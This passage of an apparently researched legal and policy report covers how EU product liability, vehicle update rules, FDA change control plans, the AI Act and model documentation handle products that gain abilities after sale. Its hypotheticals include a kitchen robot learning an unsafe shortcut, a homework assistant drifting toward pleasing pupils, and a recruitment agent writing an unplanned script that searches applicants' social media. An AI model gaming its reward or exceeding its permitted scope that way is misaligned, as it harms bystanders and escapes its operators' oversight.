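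The directive's definition of "product" now expressly includes software, and the recitals mention AI systems. Software counts whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and whether or not the customer pays for it. This mostly settles a question that American courts are still arguing about. The directive leaves out open-source software developed or supplied outside a business. It also leaves out information, such as the content of an e-book, so a chatbot vendor might argue that a dangerous recipe in an answer is information, not software. The recital on this point mentions media files, e-books and source code, but not AI-generated text.

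The directive covers death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used only for work, and the destruction or corruption of private data. If a connector gains a tool for deleting files and wipes a family's only copies of its photographs, the family could have a claim. If the family can restore them from a backup at no cost, there may be no loss to compensate. An invasion of privacy does not count by itself, so the babysitter cannot claim compensation for the face scan alone.

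### Control after the sale

The 1985 directive focused on the moment when a maker first put a product into circulation. Under Article 4(5) of the new directive, the maker may stay in control long after that. The maker is in control if it changes the product, supplies a component or update, or allows someone else to do so. It is also in control if it can send updates, even if it never does.

A judge deciding whether a product is defective has to consider when it left the maker's control. A camera sold in 2027 that the maker can still update in 2032 may therefore have to be as safe as people are entitled to expect in 2032. The camera isn't defective merely because the maker has since released a better version.

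The maker can also be liable for other companies' additions if it consents to them. In one example from the recitals, a television maker presents its set as including a video app, but the buyer has to download the app from another company's website. If a defect in the app causes damage, both companies are liable. A maker does not consent to an addition merely by making it technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to prohibit it.

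If a vendor reviews a chatbot connector and lists it in its own directory, it has probably authorised the connection. If a user enters the address of a connector that the vendor has never seen, the vendor has arguably provided only a technical possibility. The most difficult case is a tool that a developer adds to a connector after the vendor has listed it, because the vendor approved the connector but may not know about the tool.

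### When a change makes a new product

Some changes are large enough for the law to treat the result as a new product. Under Article 4(18), a court first looks for a test of "substantial modification" in the relevant product-safety law. If there is none, the change is substantial when it meets both of these conditions:

- It alters the product's original performance, purpose or type, and the maker did not foresee this in its initial risk assessment.
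- It changes the nature of the hazard, creates a new hazard or increases the risk.

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation sets a similar test for many consumer products, and the AI Act has its own definition for AI systems. Recital 39 of the liability directive is looser than Article 4(18), because it would treat a change in either intended function or risk profile as enough. The article should prevail, since recitals can help a judge interpret a directive but can't override it. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the German government's bill to implement the directive, also requires both conditions.

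Face matching changes what the doorbell camera does, but if it only labels visitors in an alert, it may not create the kind of safety hazard the test requires. The later update that unlocks the door for a matched face creates one, because the camera can now let in a burglar. That update is probably substantial, unless the maker foresaw it in its risk assessment before the sale.

A maker could exploit the exception for foreseen changes by writing in its first assessment that the product "may acquire further functions" and then arguing that it foresaw every later change. A court should reject that argument unless the maker had examined the hazard in question, such as the camera mistaking a stranger for a relative.

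A company that substantially modifies a product without the maker's authority and then supplies it becomes liable as a manufacturer. It can avoid liability by proving that the damage came from a part it had not affected. A substantial modification also extends the time for claims. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after a product goes on the market, unless the injured person has already started proceedings. For a camera first supplied in January 2027, the right would end in January 2037. If the maker substantially modifies the camera in January 2035, a person injured by the modified camera has until January 2045. An ordinary update does not change the original deadline.

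### Evidence and the lost defence

The injured person must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage. Under Article 9, however, once she has shown that her claim is plausible, the court must order the maker to disclose relevant evidence it has, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require the maker to present the evidence in an understandable form. The maker may also have to compile new documents from its records.

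This would help a claimant who, like most outsiders, has no access to the old version of a model. A court could order the vendor to disclose its test results for both versions. But the order would cover only evidence the vendor has, and Article 9 does not itself require anyone to keep a retired model. The disclosure also goes to one claimant after she has been hurt, so it does not inform other owners.

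Under Article 10, the court presumes that a product was defective if the maker fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If a case is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult even with the maker's evidence, the claimant needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, and does not have to explain how the AI system works. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

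A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. Article 11(2) removes that defence if the cause is within the manufacturer's control and the defect comes from software, a connected digital service, a missing safety update or a substantial modification. The doorbell company therefore could not avoid liability for the automatic unlocking by proving that the camera was safe when it was sold.

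The maker is also not liable if the defect was impossible to discover with the best scientific and technical knowledge available at the relevant time, regardless of what the maker itself knew. This defence is particularly relevant to latent capabilities. If researchers publish a prompt that reveals a dangerous ability while the maker still controls the model, the maker will find the defence much harder to use for injuries after that date. The article refers to the state of knowledge at launch "or" during the period of control, so courts will have to decide how the two relate.

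### A robot that learns to slide hot pans

Suppose a company sells a home robot in Germany in March 2027. The robot tidies kitchens and learns from its household. Over several months, it learns to clear the hob faster by sliding pans to the edge of the worktop, where their handles are easier to grip. The owner praises the robot for its speed. In November 2028, a pan of hot oil tips over and burns the babysitter's arm.

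The robot and its software are products, and a burn is damage that the directive covers. The babysitter needs no contract with the company, because anyone injured by a defective product can claim. She is in a much better position than she was with the camera, where her complaint was about privacy.

She must then show that the robot was less safe than people are entitled to expect. Under Article 7(2)(c), the court must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning or acquire new features. According to Recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm." She has a strong case, because people can reasonably expect a kitchen robot not to teach itself to balance hot oil on the edge of a worktop.

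To prove it, she can ask for the company's tests, software versions, complaints and any data the robot sent back. If the record of what the robot learned exists only on the robot, she may need the owner's help, since the directive leaves access to third parties' evidence to national law. She could argue that spilling hot oil is an obvious malfunction, and the company would reply that the robot was doing exactly what it had learned to do. If the court accepts that the learning process makes proof excessively difficult, she needs to show only that a defect is likely.

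The company will want to argue that every robot was safe when it left the factory and that this one learned the habit in somebody's kitchen. If the company can still send updates, Article 11(2) probably blocks that defence, because recital 50 treats machine-learning algorithms as a possible source of later defects for which the maker remains liable. If the robot can't receive updates, the company could argue that it gave up control when it sold the robot. The babysitter would answer that the robot was already defective in March 2027 because nothing stopped its learning system from adopting dangerous shortcuts.

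The owner's praise doesn't reduce the company's liability to the babysitter either, because under Article 13 liability does not fall when a third party also contributed to the accident. The company would also struggle to argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, because developers of learning systems have long known that such systems can find unwanted shortcuts.

It is less clear whether the learned habit counts as a substantial modification. Recital 40 expressly allows for a substantial modification through an AI system's continuous learning, and dates it to when the modification is "actually made". But a robot that improves its grip a little each day has no obvious date of modification, and the company may have foreseen some learning in its risk assessment. The babysitter doesn't need to resolve this, because the company has already lost its defence due to the defect coming from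 software. The date would matter only if she were suing more than ten years after the robot went on the market.

### What a warning can change

The liability directive does not require the company to tell owners what their robots have learned, or even to supply updates, although the company may have to pay if a missing safety update causes damage. Under the directive, a maker is liable because its product is defective, and a warning affects the claim only indirectly, whereas under the American duty to warn after sale, the failure to warn is itself the wrong.

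A warning in the manual that the robot may learn unsafe habits would not help the company much. A court considers a product's instructions and presentation, but under recital 31 a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A maker also can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect.

A specific warning could do more. Suppose the company notices the habit in several homes and tells owners to keep their robots away from the hob until it has sent a fix. An owner who follows this advice prevents the accident, so there is nothing to compensate. If she ignores the message and is burned, a court may reduce or refuse her compensation. If the babysitter is burned and didn't know about the message, her compensation should stay the same, because she wasn't the one who ignored it.

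The company would be in a still better position if it sent a repair with the warning. If an owner fails to install a safety update, the maker may escape liability for the product's lack of that update, and a court can reduce the owner's compensation if her failure was negligent. If the company can install the update itself, a judge may question why it sent only a warning.

Strict liability also gives the maker less reason to avoid learning about dangers than a knowledge-based rule does. The company pays for the harm a defective robot causes whether or not it noticed the danger, so monitoring can only reduce the number of injuries. The company might still fear that a warning will look like an admission, which the directive partly addresses. Courts must consider recalls and similar safety measures, but under recital 34 these should not by themselves create a presumption that the product was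 defective.

Other laws impose the actual duties to warn. The General Product Safety Regulation requires a manufacturer that has reason to believe its consumer product is dangerous to act at once and inform consumers. National fault-based liability also still applies alongside the directive. German courts, for example, have long expected makers to monitor how their products perform after sale and to warn of dangers that emerge. These duties would cover the sliding pans but not a harmless new way of folding towels.

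### Older products with new software

Suppose the doorbell camera is one of the millions of connected devices that were on the market before 9 December 2026, and its maker adds the automatic unlocking in 2027. The maker would prefer the 1985 rules, under which it could argue that the defect arose after the camera went on the market. The old rules also let countries exclude the first 500 euros of property damage, and they have no equivalent to the new provisions on access to evidence.

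The recitals contain the text that best supports an injured person's claim. Under recital 39, a substantially modified product counts as a new product once someone supplies it again. Recital 40 applies the same principle to software and treats the product as "made available on the market or put into service" when the modification takes place. Together, they suggest that a camera from 2025 can count as a new product in 2027 if it is substantially modified that year.

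The maker has a good reply based on the directive's wording. The new directive applies to products "placed on the market" after the cut-off, which its definitions limit to the first time a product is made available. Recital 40 uses the broader phrase "made available", which can happen many times. The new rules also apply to products through "putting into service", but that term covers only products that were not placed on the market before their first use. The article on time limits similarly distinguishes the original placing of a product on the market from its later availability after a modification. If lawmakers had wanted the new rules to cover old cameras, they could have said so in the provision on old products.

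The weakness in that reply is its assumption that the camera is still the same product. If the modification creates a new product, that product first becomes available in 2027. This reasoning is easier to accept when another company makes the modification, because the directive expressly treats that company as the manufacturer of the modified product. When the original maker updates its own product, the injured person has to rely more on the recitals.

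She has another argument that doesn't depend on recital 40. Software is now a product in its own right, and the directive treats an update as a component. If the maker first released the unlocking software in 2027, she could say that it went on the market that year, however old the camera is. The new rules would then apply to the update but not to a fault in the camera's old wiring. The maker could reply, as in the American debate, that an update is only maintenance, but that reply is again weak for software that controls a lock.

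The German bill doesn't settle the dispute, because it keeps the old law for products that went on the market on or before 8 December 2026 and has no special rule for later updates. The stronger reading is probably that the new rules cover a substantial modification, or at least the new software in it, while ordinary updates to an old device do not bring the whole device under them. But the text supports arguments on both sides, and the EU's Court of Justice may have to decide.

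### National laws

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the liability directive into national law. Less than four months before that deadline, a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and the firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

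Germany's parliament later scheduled a vote for 8 October, according to *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026), and passed the law that week, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). In Austria, the public consultation on a draft had closed on 12 November, but as of 4 December the government had not yet sent a bill to parliament, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

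The delay matters to injured people because they generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. If a country misses the deadline, its judges have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot rewrite it. A person who loses out may have a claim against the state for failing to act, but this is a slow way to get compensation.

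National laws may also differ in content, even though the directive generally forbids countries to be stricter or more lenient. Countries may refuse the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to refuse it while Germany mostly keeps it. The maker of a product with a previously unknown latent capability could therefore be liable in Finland but not in Germany. Finland and Sweden have also proposed making it easier to show that a case is too complex for ordinary proof, which the directive doesn't clearly allow.

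The European Commission withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove and helped claimants get evidence about high-risk AI systems. It would not have required vendors to tell customers when a product gained a new ability. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed the MEP Brando Benifei about the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for a new attempt. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers were split over bringing such liability rules back.

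## Notice rules for cars, medical devices and high-risk AI

The laws on contracts, deception and injury seldom require a company to announce a new ability just because a product has gained it, though Article 19 of the EU's digital-content directive is an exception. For cars, medical devices and some uses of AI, lawmakers have written rules about the change itself.

### Updates that change a car

Suppose the doorbell's owner also has a car with ordinary cruise control. An over-the-air update adds a feature that steers, brakes and accelerates on motorways while she watches the road. Engineers call this Level 2, or partial driving automation. She still has to be ready to take over at any moment, so she is in danger if she overestimates the feature.

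Since January 2023, California's *Vehicle Code section 24011.5* has required a manufacturer to give a car's owner a "distinct notice" when it sends a software update that adds a partial driving automation feature. The notice must name the feature and clearly describe its functions and limitations.

Many other countries, including those of the European Union, apply *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) from UNECE, a United Nations body that sets common vehicle standards. A carmaker must satisfy the regulation before an authority will approve a type of vehicle. In China, two government agencies issued separate rules in February 2025. The law firm CMS summarizes them in *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission, Recall*.

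| Part | California | UN Regulation 156 | China's 2025 notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An update adds partial driving automation | Any over-the-air update | Any over-the-air update |
| Content | The feature's name, functions and limitations | The purpose, changes to vehicle functions, duration, functions unavailable meanwhile, and safety instructions | The purpose, the changes, duration, and functions unavailable meanwhile |
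| Recipient | The buyer or owner | The vehicle's user | The vehicle's user, and both agencies |
| Timing | At the time of the upgrade | Before the update and again afterwards | Before the update, with the user's confirmation, and again afterwards |
| Sanction | None stated for a missing notice | The authority can withdraw its approval | None of its own, but general fines may apply |

An owner in California gets the most useful notice about the steering feature, because only California requires the maker to describe the feature's limits. Under Regulation 156, the maker could tell owners "This update adds motorway steering" without saying that the feature may not react to a stopped lorry.

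California's trigger is much narrower than those in the UN and Chinese rules, which cover changes to the car's functions generally. For example, section 24011.5 would not require a notice if an update switched on a camera that watches the driver. The word "adds" may also cause disputes. If an update extends a steering feature from motorways to city streets, the maker could argue that it has improved an old feature, not added one. The owner could reply that steering through a crossroads is a different feature from steering along a motorway, even if the maker uses the same name for both. The owner has the better argument on safety, but the text does not settle the point.

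The rules also differ in whom they protect. California's notice goes to the owner, including someone who bought the car second-hand, but not to someone who borrows it. Regulation 156 refers to the "vehicle user", who may be a borrower, although a message that appeared on the screen before they borrowed the car will not help them.

Regulation 156 is weaker than the table suggests. The carmaker must show the authority how the user "is able to be informed", a phrase Zastrow (2021) also uses in slides on the regulation for the carmaker Stellantis. An authority can check that the car has a screen and a procedure for displaying messages, but the regulation does not require it to approve each message. One notice can also cover a group of similar updates. The carmaker must keep a far more detailed record for the authority, which the owner has no right under the regulation to see. This record includes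 which systems each update may affect, whether the update affects their compliance with the rules, and confirmation that it passed its tests.

### What happens if a carmaker says nothing

California's section does not state a penalty for failing to give the notice. It classes a breach as a misleading advertisement only when a company names or markets a feature as if the car could drive itself. California DMV's *Consumer Notices for Semiautonomous Vehicles* (2023), a memo to the industry, applies that label to a missing notice too. The memo discusses sales of new cars and does not mention updates, and a court might prefer the statute's narrower wording.

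The section also divides responsibility between manufacturers and dealers. A manufacturer must supply dealers with recommended wording, and is not in breach if it does so and the dealer fails to pass the notice on. A dealer is protected if the manufacturer supplied no wording. Over-the-air updates normally involve no dealer, so the manufacturer alone is responsible for the notice.

Lawsuits may be the more serious threat. The section preserves claims for negligence and defective products even when a company complies. If the company fails to give notice and an owner crashes because she misunderstood the new feature, that failure would be strong evidence that the company was careless. She would not need to rely on the vaguer four-part test for post-sale warnings to show what the company should have told her.

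The harshest penalty under Regulation 156 is to withdraw approval from a whole type of vehicle, which stops the maker from selling it. That is too severe for one vague message, so authorities will probably save it for bigger failures.

The countries behind the regulation amended it in November 2025 by a vote of 42 to none, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, a page on a site that tracks vehicle rules. According to the site's summary of the proposal, the amendment concerns software identification numbers, which link the software in a car to the approvals it needs. The change helps inspectors more than owners. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) also lists an April proposal to revise the optional guidance on how makers can show that they comply, including with the rule on notifying users. It lists another proposal that would free makers from declaring software versions to the authority at every update,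 on the ground that they will already declare them elsewhere.

### China's four kinds of update

China relies much more on telling the state. CMS describes four kinds of update, and the maker's duties depend on which kind it is sending:

- If the update leaves the car's main technical parameters alone, the maker files a record with the agencies and can then send it.
- If the update changes those parameters, the maker needs a permit for the changed product as well as the filing.
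- If the update concerns autonomous driving, the maker needs a permit under the rules for admitting vehicles to the market.
- If the update fixes a defect, the maker must follow the recall rules and stop making and selling the defective cars.

The 2025 notice added details of driver-assistance systems to the main technical parameters. The maker would therefore probably need a permit before sending the motorway steering update, and the owner would have to confirm the update before it ran. Of the three sets of rules for cars, only China's expressly gives her that choice. The list of what the message to her must contain does not mention the feature's limits, so she could confirm the update without knowing them.

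The notice sets no fines for breaking its terms, so CMS refers to older laws. A company that fails to file required information and ignores an order to correct this can be fined 50,000 to 200,000 yuan, roughly $7,000 to $28,000. A fine of that size would have little effect on a large carmaker, but losing permission to sell a model would be much more serious.

In April 2025, China's industry ministry called in nearly 60 representatives of carmakers and told them to test their systems, avoid exaggerated advertising and fulfil their duty to inform, according to SMM's *MIIT automobile producers must fully conduct combined driving assistance test verification*. That August, the market regulator published draft rules that would forbid companies to send updates without filing them, send software they had not tested thoroughly, or use an update to hide a defect, according to Yicai Global's *China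 Solicits Feedback on Draft Rules for Intelligent Connected Vehicle Control*. An update that quietly fixes a defect makes the owner's car safer, but she never learns that the car was dangerous before or that the defect may explain an accident she had.

### Medical devices and changes agreed in advance

Carmakers usually decide on a change and then tell people about it, but American medical-device law lets a company agree on a change with the regulator long before making it.

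A company that wants to make a significant change to an authorised medical device normally has to apply to the FDA again, which is slow for software that its maker wants to retrain every few months. In December 2022, Congress created an alternative, now in *§ 360e–4* of the U.S. Code. A company can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application, and if the FDA authorises the plan, the company can later make the changes in it without applying again. The device must also be safe and effective without any of the changes.

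The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), asks a company to describe its planned changes, explain how it will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. The plan is optional. At a webinar on the previous version of the guidance, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), officials said that before making a change, a company should check that the plan describes it and that the company has followed the methods and met the performance targets in the plan. If either check fails, the company must follow the ordinary rules and may have to apply again.

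Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, describes a hypothetical product the FDA uses to illustrate this. Software in an intensive-care unit reads a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient's condition becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms without missing more real emergencies.

Suppose the plan says that every new version must catch at least 95% of emergencies. One retrained version catches 96% and gives a third fewer false alarms, so the maker can release it. Another halves the false alarms but catches only 93%, so the plan does not cover it, even though it describes that kind of change. A third catches 97% and also turns out to predict emergencies ten minutes before they happen. The maker cannot use a plan about reducing false alarms to start selling an early-warning system. It would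 have to consider a new application for that function, however well it worked.

No earlier plan could have covered Apple's hearing-aid software for AirPods Pro, because the FDA authorises a plan together with a particular medical device and the headphones were not yet one. A company can use a plan to improve a device that the FDA has already examined, but not to turn an ordinary product into a medical device.

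Many devices reach the American market because they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. If that older device has since changed under a plan, the law requires the maker of the new device to compare it with the version the FDA reviewed, not the changed one. Otherwise, each new device could build on the last one's changes and move further from anything the FDA had reviewed.

### What doctors and patients learn

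The statute does not require a company to tell users each time a device gains an ability under its plan. It provides that the FDA "may require" a plan to include labelling for safe use as the device changes, and notification if the device does not function as intended under the plan. This notification power would not cover a new version that works as planned.

The FDA's guidance goes further by recommending that a device's label disclose that the device has a plan for changes, according to Brown and Szewczyk (2025) in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. After a change, the label should describe what the maker changed, the evidence for the new version, any effect on the device's inputs and outputs, and how users will hear about changes. The law firm Knobbe Martens likewise describes labelling that covers the plan and the changes made under it. According to Healthcare Dive, the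 labelling is meant to tell users that they may need to install updates and that the device's performance may change.

These are recommendations, since FDA guidance does not bind companies unless it cites a statute or regulation, but a plan can give them more force. FDA Law Blog notes that the FDA expects a plan to include update procedures and address user training. If a company's plan promises to brief nurses before each release and the company skips a briefing, it has arguably not followed the plan. The change might then need a new application, and selling a significantly changed device without a required authorisation breaks federal law. Companies could avoid this problem by making vague promises, so FDA reviewers have a good reason to insist on specific ones.

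A medical device's label is written for the people who use the device, such as nurses and doctors. These rules do not require anybody to tell the patient that the software has changed, even though the device monitors her and its errors can hurt her.

### High-risk AI in the European Union

The AI Act extends the idea of planned changes well beyond medicine. Its high-risk category has two main branches. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including many systems that screen job applicants, assess students or judge people's creditworthiness. Annex I lists product-safety laws, and AI that is part of a product covered by those laws, such as a medical device, can also be high-risk. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, marks this year's amendments in the text of the Act.

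Before selling a high-risk system, the provider (usually the company that developed it) must complete a conformity assessment, which is a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 3(23), a later change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in that assessment, and it also does one of these things:

- It affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk AI.
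- It changes the intended purpose for which the provider had the system assessed.

Under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, a substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, even if the customer already has the system and nobody intends to sell it again. The liability directive also uses the term "substantial modification", but its test concerns new hazards.

If a vendor updates a tool for ranking written job applications so that it can also score recorded interviews, and the original assessment did not cover this, the vendor has changed the tool's purpose and must have it assessed again. An unplanned update that only makes the tool load faster probably affects neither compliance nor purpose. If the tool keeps learning from new applications, Article 43(4) exempts from reassessment any changes that the vendor planned in advance and described in its technical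 documentation.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the instructions for use of a high-risk system to describe its capabilities and limits, and any changes to the system and its performance that the vendor predetermined at the initial conformity assessment. An employer that buys a tool for ranking job applicants therefore learns at purchase that the ranking may change in certain ways, but Article 13 does not expressly require the vendor to notify the employer when it does. There is still a fair argument that the vendor must do so, because the instructions must be correct, and instructions that mention only written applications become incorrect once the tool can also score interviews.

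The Act directs these instructions to "deployers", a term that excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. The doorbell's owner is not a deployer, so Article 13 would do little to inform her even if the Act classed her camera's face matching as high-risk. Job applicants are slightly better off, because an employer must tell them when a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them. But the employer need not say that the system has gained an ability since the last round of hiring. A public EU database will hold basic details of most systems listed in Annex III, and providers must keep their entries up to date, so an applicant could also look there.

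A provider that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two, and this year's amendments extended that rule to somewhat larger firms. These fines are much larger than those in China's recall rules.

### The dates after the 2026 amendments

These rules do not yet protect job applicants. The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products under Annex I. The amendments did not change the wording of Articles 3(23), 13 and 43(4). They also did not formally postpone Article 43, but there is little to check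 in a reassessment until the requirements apply.

Systems lawfully put on the market before the deadline, such as a recruitment tool released in November 2027, are also exempt from the requirements until their design changes significantly. Selling a single unit before the deadline is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

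This adds a compliance cost to large updates but not to small ones. A vendor that adds interview scoring in 2028 may bring its whole tool under the Act for the first time. To avoid this, it could hold the feature back, launch it as a separate product, or release it in pieces and argue that none was significant. Regulators could counter the last tactic by comparing the tool with the version on sale before the deadline rather than the previous one. American device law takes a similar approach when it ignores changes made under a plan.

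The amendments also moved machinery, which may include some robots, out of the AI Act's main system. The European Commission must add equivalent requirements to machinery law, which must apply by August 2028. The Commission can also exempt medical devices and certain other products from individual requirements of the Act, including those in Article 13, where the product's own safety law protects people at least as well.

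Article 25(4), one of the amended provisions, could help a vendor that depends on someone else's model. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model or tool inside it to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The amendments made failure to do so punishable by a fine. The recruitment company could use this agreement to require notice before its supplier replaces the model. The Act has separate duties for makers of general-purpose models, but a contract can name a date and a contact person.

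### Notice at each change or approval in advance

The rules for cars and medical devices guard against different problems. With cars, the user gets current information through a notice at each change, but usually nobody checks whether the notice is accurate or the change was wise. Changes to medical devices are approved in advance, so an expert can examine the evidence before anybody is at risk, but the user may hear only that performance "may change".

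Intensive-care nurses need both FDA review and notice when an alarm's software changes. They cannot judge whether the maker tested the alarm properly, so they depend on the FDA for that. But a nurse who has learned to wait for a second alarm before running to the bed may have to drop that habit on the day an update reduces false alarms, and she cannot learn that date from the FDA's approval of an update plan two years earlier.

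How well advance approval works also depends on how strictly someone limits the range of changes it covers. Companies would like a plan that covers every change they might later want to make. The FDA expects a plan to set out each specific modification, and its staff decide whether the range is acceptable. In the EU, providers carry out their own conformity assessments for most uses in Annex III, so they decide which changes count as planned, and a regulator may not review that decision until something goes wrong. This makes the European system easier to abuse, although the fines give careful providers some reason to be honest.

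The two methods work better together. A regulator could approve a range of changes and also require a short message whenever one of them affects something the user relies on. The FDA's labelling advice comes fairly close to this, but it is only advice. California's rule requires a good description of the steering feature but does not itself require anyone to approve the feature first.

### Changes that nobody sends

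All of these rules work best when a company decides to change a product and knows when it has done so. A self-modifying product may change without the company choosing the change or knowing when it happened.

Suppose a car learns from its owner's driving and, after six months, begins to steer through a sharp bend where it used to hand control back to her. California's rule applies when a company provides an update or upgrade, and here the company has sent nothing. UN Regulation 156 treats an update as a package that installs a new version of the software, which does not include behavior the car learned on the road. China's rules also cover upgrades that the manufacturer carries out. If the car sent its data to the manufacturer and received a retrained model in return, the UN and Chinese rules would apply, even though the owner would see the same change in how the car drives.

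Medical-device law deals with learning more directly. The December 2024 version of the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* expressly covered devices whose software changes the model automatically, which it called "continuous learning". The maker still has to describe the changes and set the tests in advance. An alarm can therefore adjust its threshold to each patient every night without a new application, as long as it stays within limits the FDA has approved. A label can warn that the threshold changes, but a separate notice for each adjustment would be useless to a busy ward.

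Under the AI Act, a change can count as a substantial modification even if no human made it. Suppose the recruitment tool is an agent, and it writes and saves a script that searches applicants' social-media pages. The vendor did not plan this change, which could easily affect the tool's compliance with the rules on data and accuracy. The vendor would then have to do a new assessment, but may not know this if the script exists only on one employer's server.

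Article 12 of the Act partly addresses this problem by requiring high-risk systems to automatically log events that help identify a substantial modification. Employers have to monitor how the tool works and keep any logs they control for at least six months. If the agent saves a new script on 3 March and the log records it, somebody can find the script later. But the Act does not require the log to trigger an alert, so the script could run for months before anybody reads the entry.

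A vendor could try to bring self-modification within an approved range by limiting results instead of listing changes. It might allow the agent to save a tool only if the tool reads nothing except the application files, passes a fixed set of tests and can be removed with one command. The system would block anything else until a person had reviewed it. This would suit a narrow product such as the hospital alarm, where the maker can define a good result. It suits a general agent much less well, because an agent that can write any program can gain abilities its maker never thought to test for. The regulator and the customer would learn almost nothing from a plan loose enough to permit all of those abilities.

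## Model cards, system cards and release notes

Most AI models fall outside the special rules for cars, medical devices and high-risk systems. The public learns about these models mainly from documents that their developers write, often voluntarily. Some documents describe a model at release, and others record later changes.

### One card for one version

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, proposed that developers publish a short, standardised document with each model so that people choosing between models could compare them. The card has nine sections, according to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022). The first gives basic details, including the release date, version, licence and who to contact. Later sections include the training and test data, how the developer measured performance, and ethical risks. The 2018 paper included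 a sample card for a program that detects smiles in photographs. Developers are also meant to report results for different groups of people, because a smile detector that performs well on average could still fail badly on older faces.

The version and date are essential because test results apply only to the version tested. Suppose the company that supplies the doorbell's face matching publishes a card in March, reporting that the model misidentifies 1% of adults and 5% of children. In June it retrains the model on more children's faces. The error rate for children falls to 2%, but the rate for adults rises to 3%. The March card still correctly describes the March model, but an owner who reads it in July will trust her camera too much when it names an adult, unless she can find out which version the camera is running.

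A company can keep its model cards current by publishing a new one for each version. This is manageable if it releases two versions a year, but much harder if the system learns every day and has no clear versions.

### Reward Reports

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) proposed the Reward Report, a document to be used alongside model cards for systems trained by reinforcement learning. In this training, a system receives a score, called a reward, for what it does and adjusts itself to earn more. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Thomas Krendl Gilbert and colleagues, developed the idea. Designers record in the report what they are rewarding and why, and keep revising it for as long as people use the system.

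*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) describes a form with six sections. One covers performance measures and the ways the system might fail. Another covers which outside bodies the system will deal with and how it will remain accountable to them. The final section covers maintenance, including how often the designers will update the report and what events should prompt an earlier update.

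Describing a system's reward is useful because the reward can stay the same while the system's abilities change. Suppose a homework assistant keeps learning from pupils who press a "helpful" button. A card listing its abilities will soon be out of date. A Reward Report would tell parents that the assistant is learning to please pupils, so they could guess that it will drift towards doing the homework itself.

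A report of this kind is less useful for predicting abilities that don't follow from the reward, such as a script that an agent happens to save. It also takes more work than a card, because somebody has to keep writing it after the launch, when the team may have moved on to the next product. A company may also regard its choice of rewards as a trade secret.

### One model's first month

A system card is longer than a model card and usually covers safeguards as well as the model. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it describes its safety testing in public system cards for "big new launches". For smaller updates, users mostly have to rely on release notes.

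Companies use these names inconsistently. *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, links to a "model card" and lists the model's context window, output limit, knowledge cutoff and price. Those details belong on a specification sheet and do not show where the model fails.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July 2026 shows how the documents work together. The company's *Model Release Notes* described the model as OpenAI's flagship for complex work in areas such as coding, science and computer use. For developers, OpenAI listed new functions, including a trial feature for coordinating several agents.

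Four weeks later, on 6 August, OpenAI put an updated GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* promised "more reliable facts, more focused answers" and a slider for choosing how much thought the model puts into a response. That day, the developers' changelog recorded that the model behind "chat-latest" had changed, but did not explain how. *Model Release Notes*, the most natural place for a reader to look, has an entry for 18 August but none for this update. It also omits the June update to GPT-5.5 Instant, then the most-used model in ChatGPT. Business customers have another list to check, *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*.

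The August update changed only the ordinary chat part of ChatGPT, not Work and Codex, two agents in the same product. A subscriber could therefore use two different versions of "GPT-5.6 Sol" on the same day, and she could not tell which one a card described if it gave only that name.

The note also gave no evidence for "more reliable facts". OpenAI was more precise in June, when it announced a new dictation model and reported that the word error rate was at least 10% lower than before in the main languages it had tested. A similar figure for factual accuracy would help users who rely on ChatGPT for facts.

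### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

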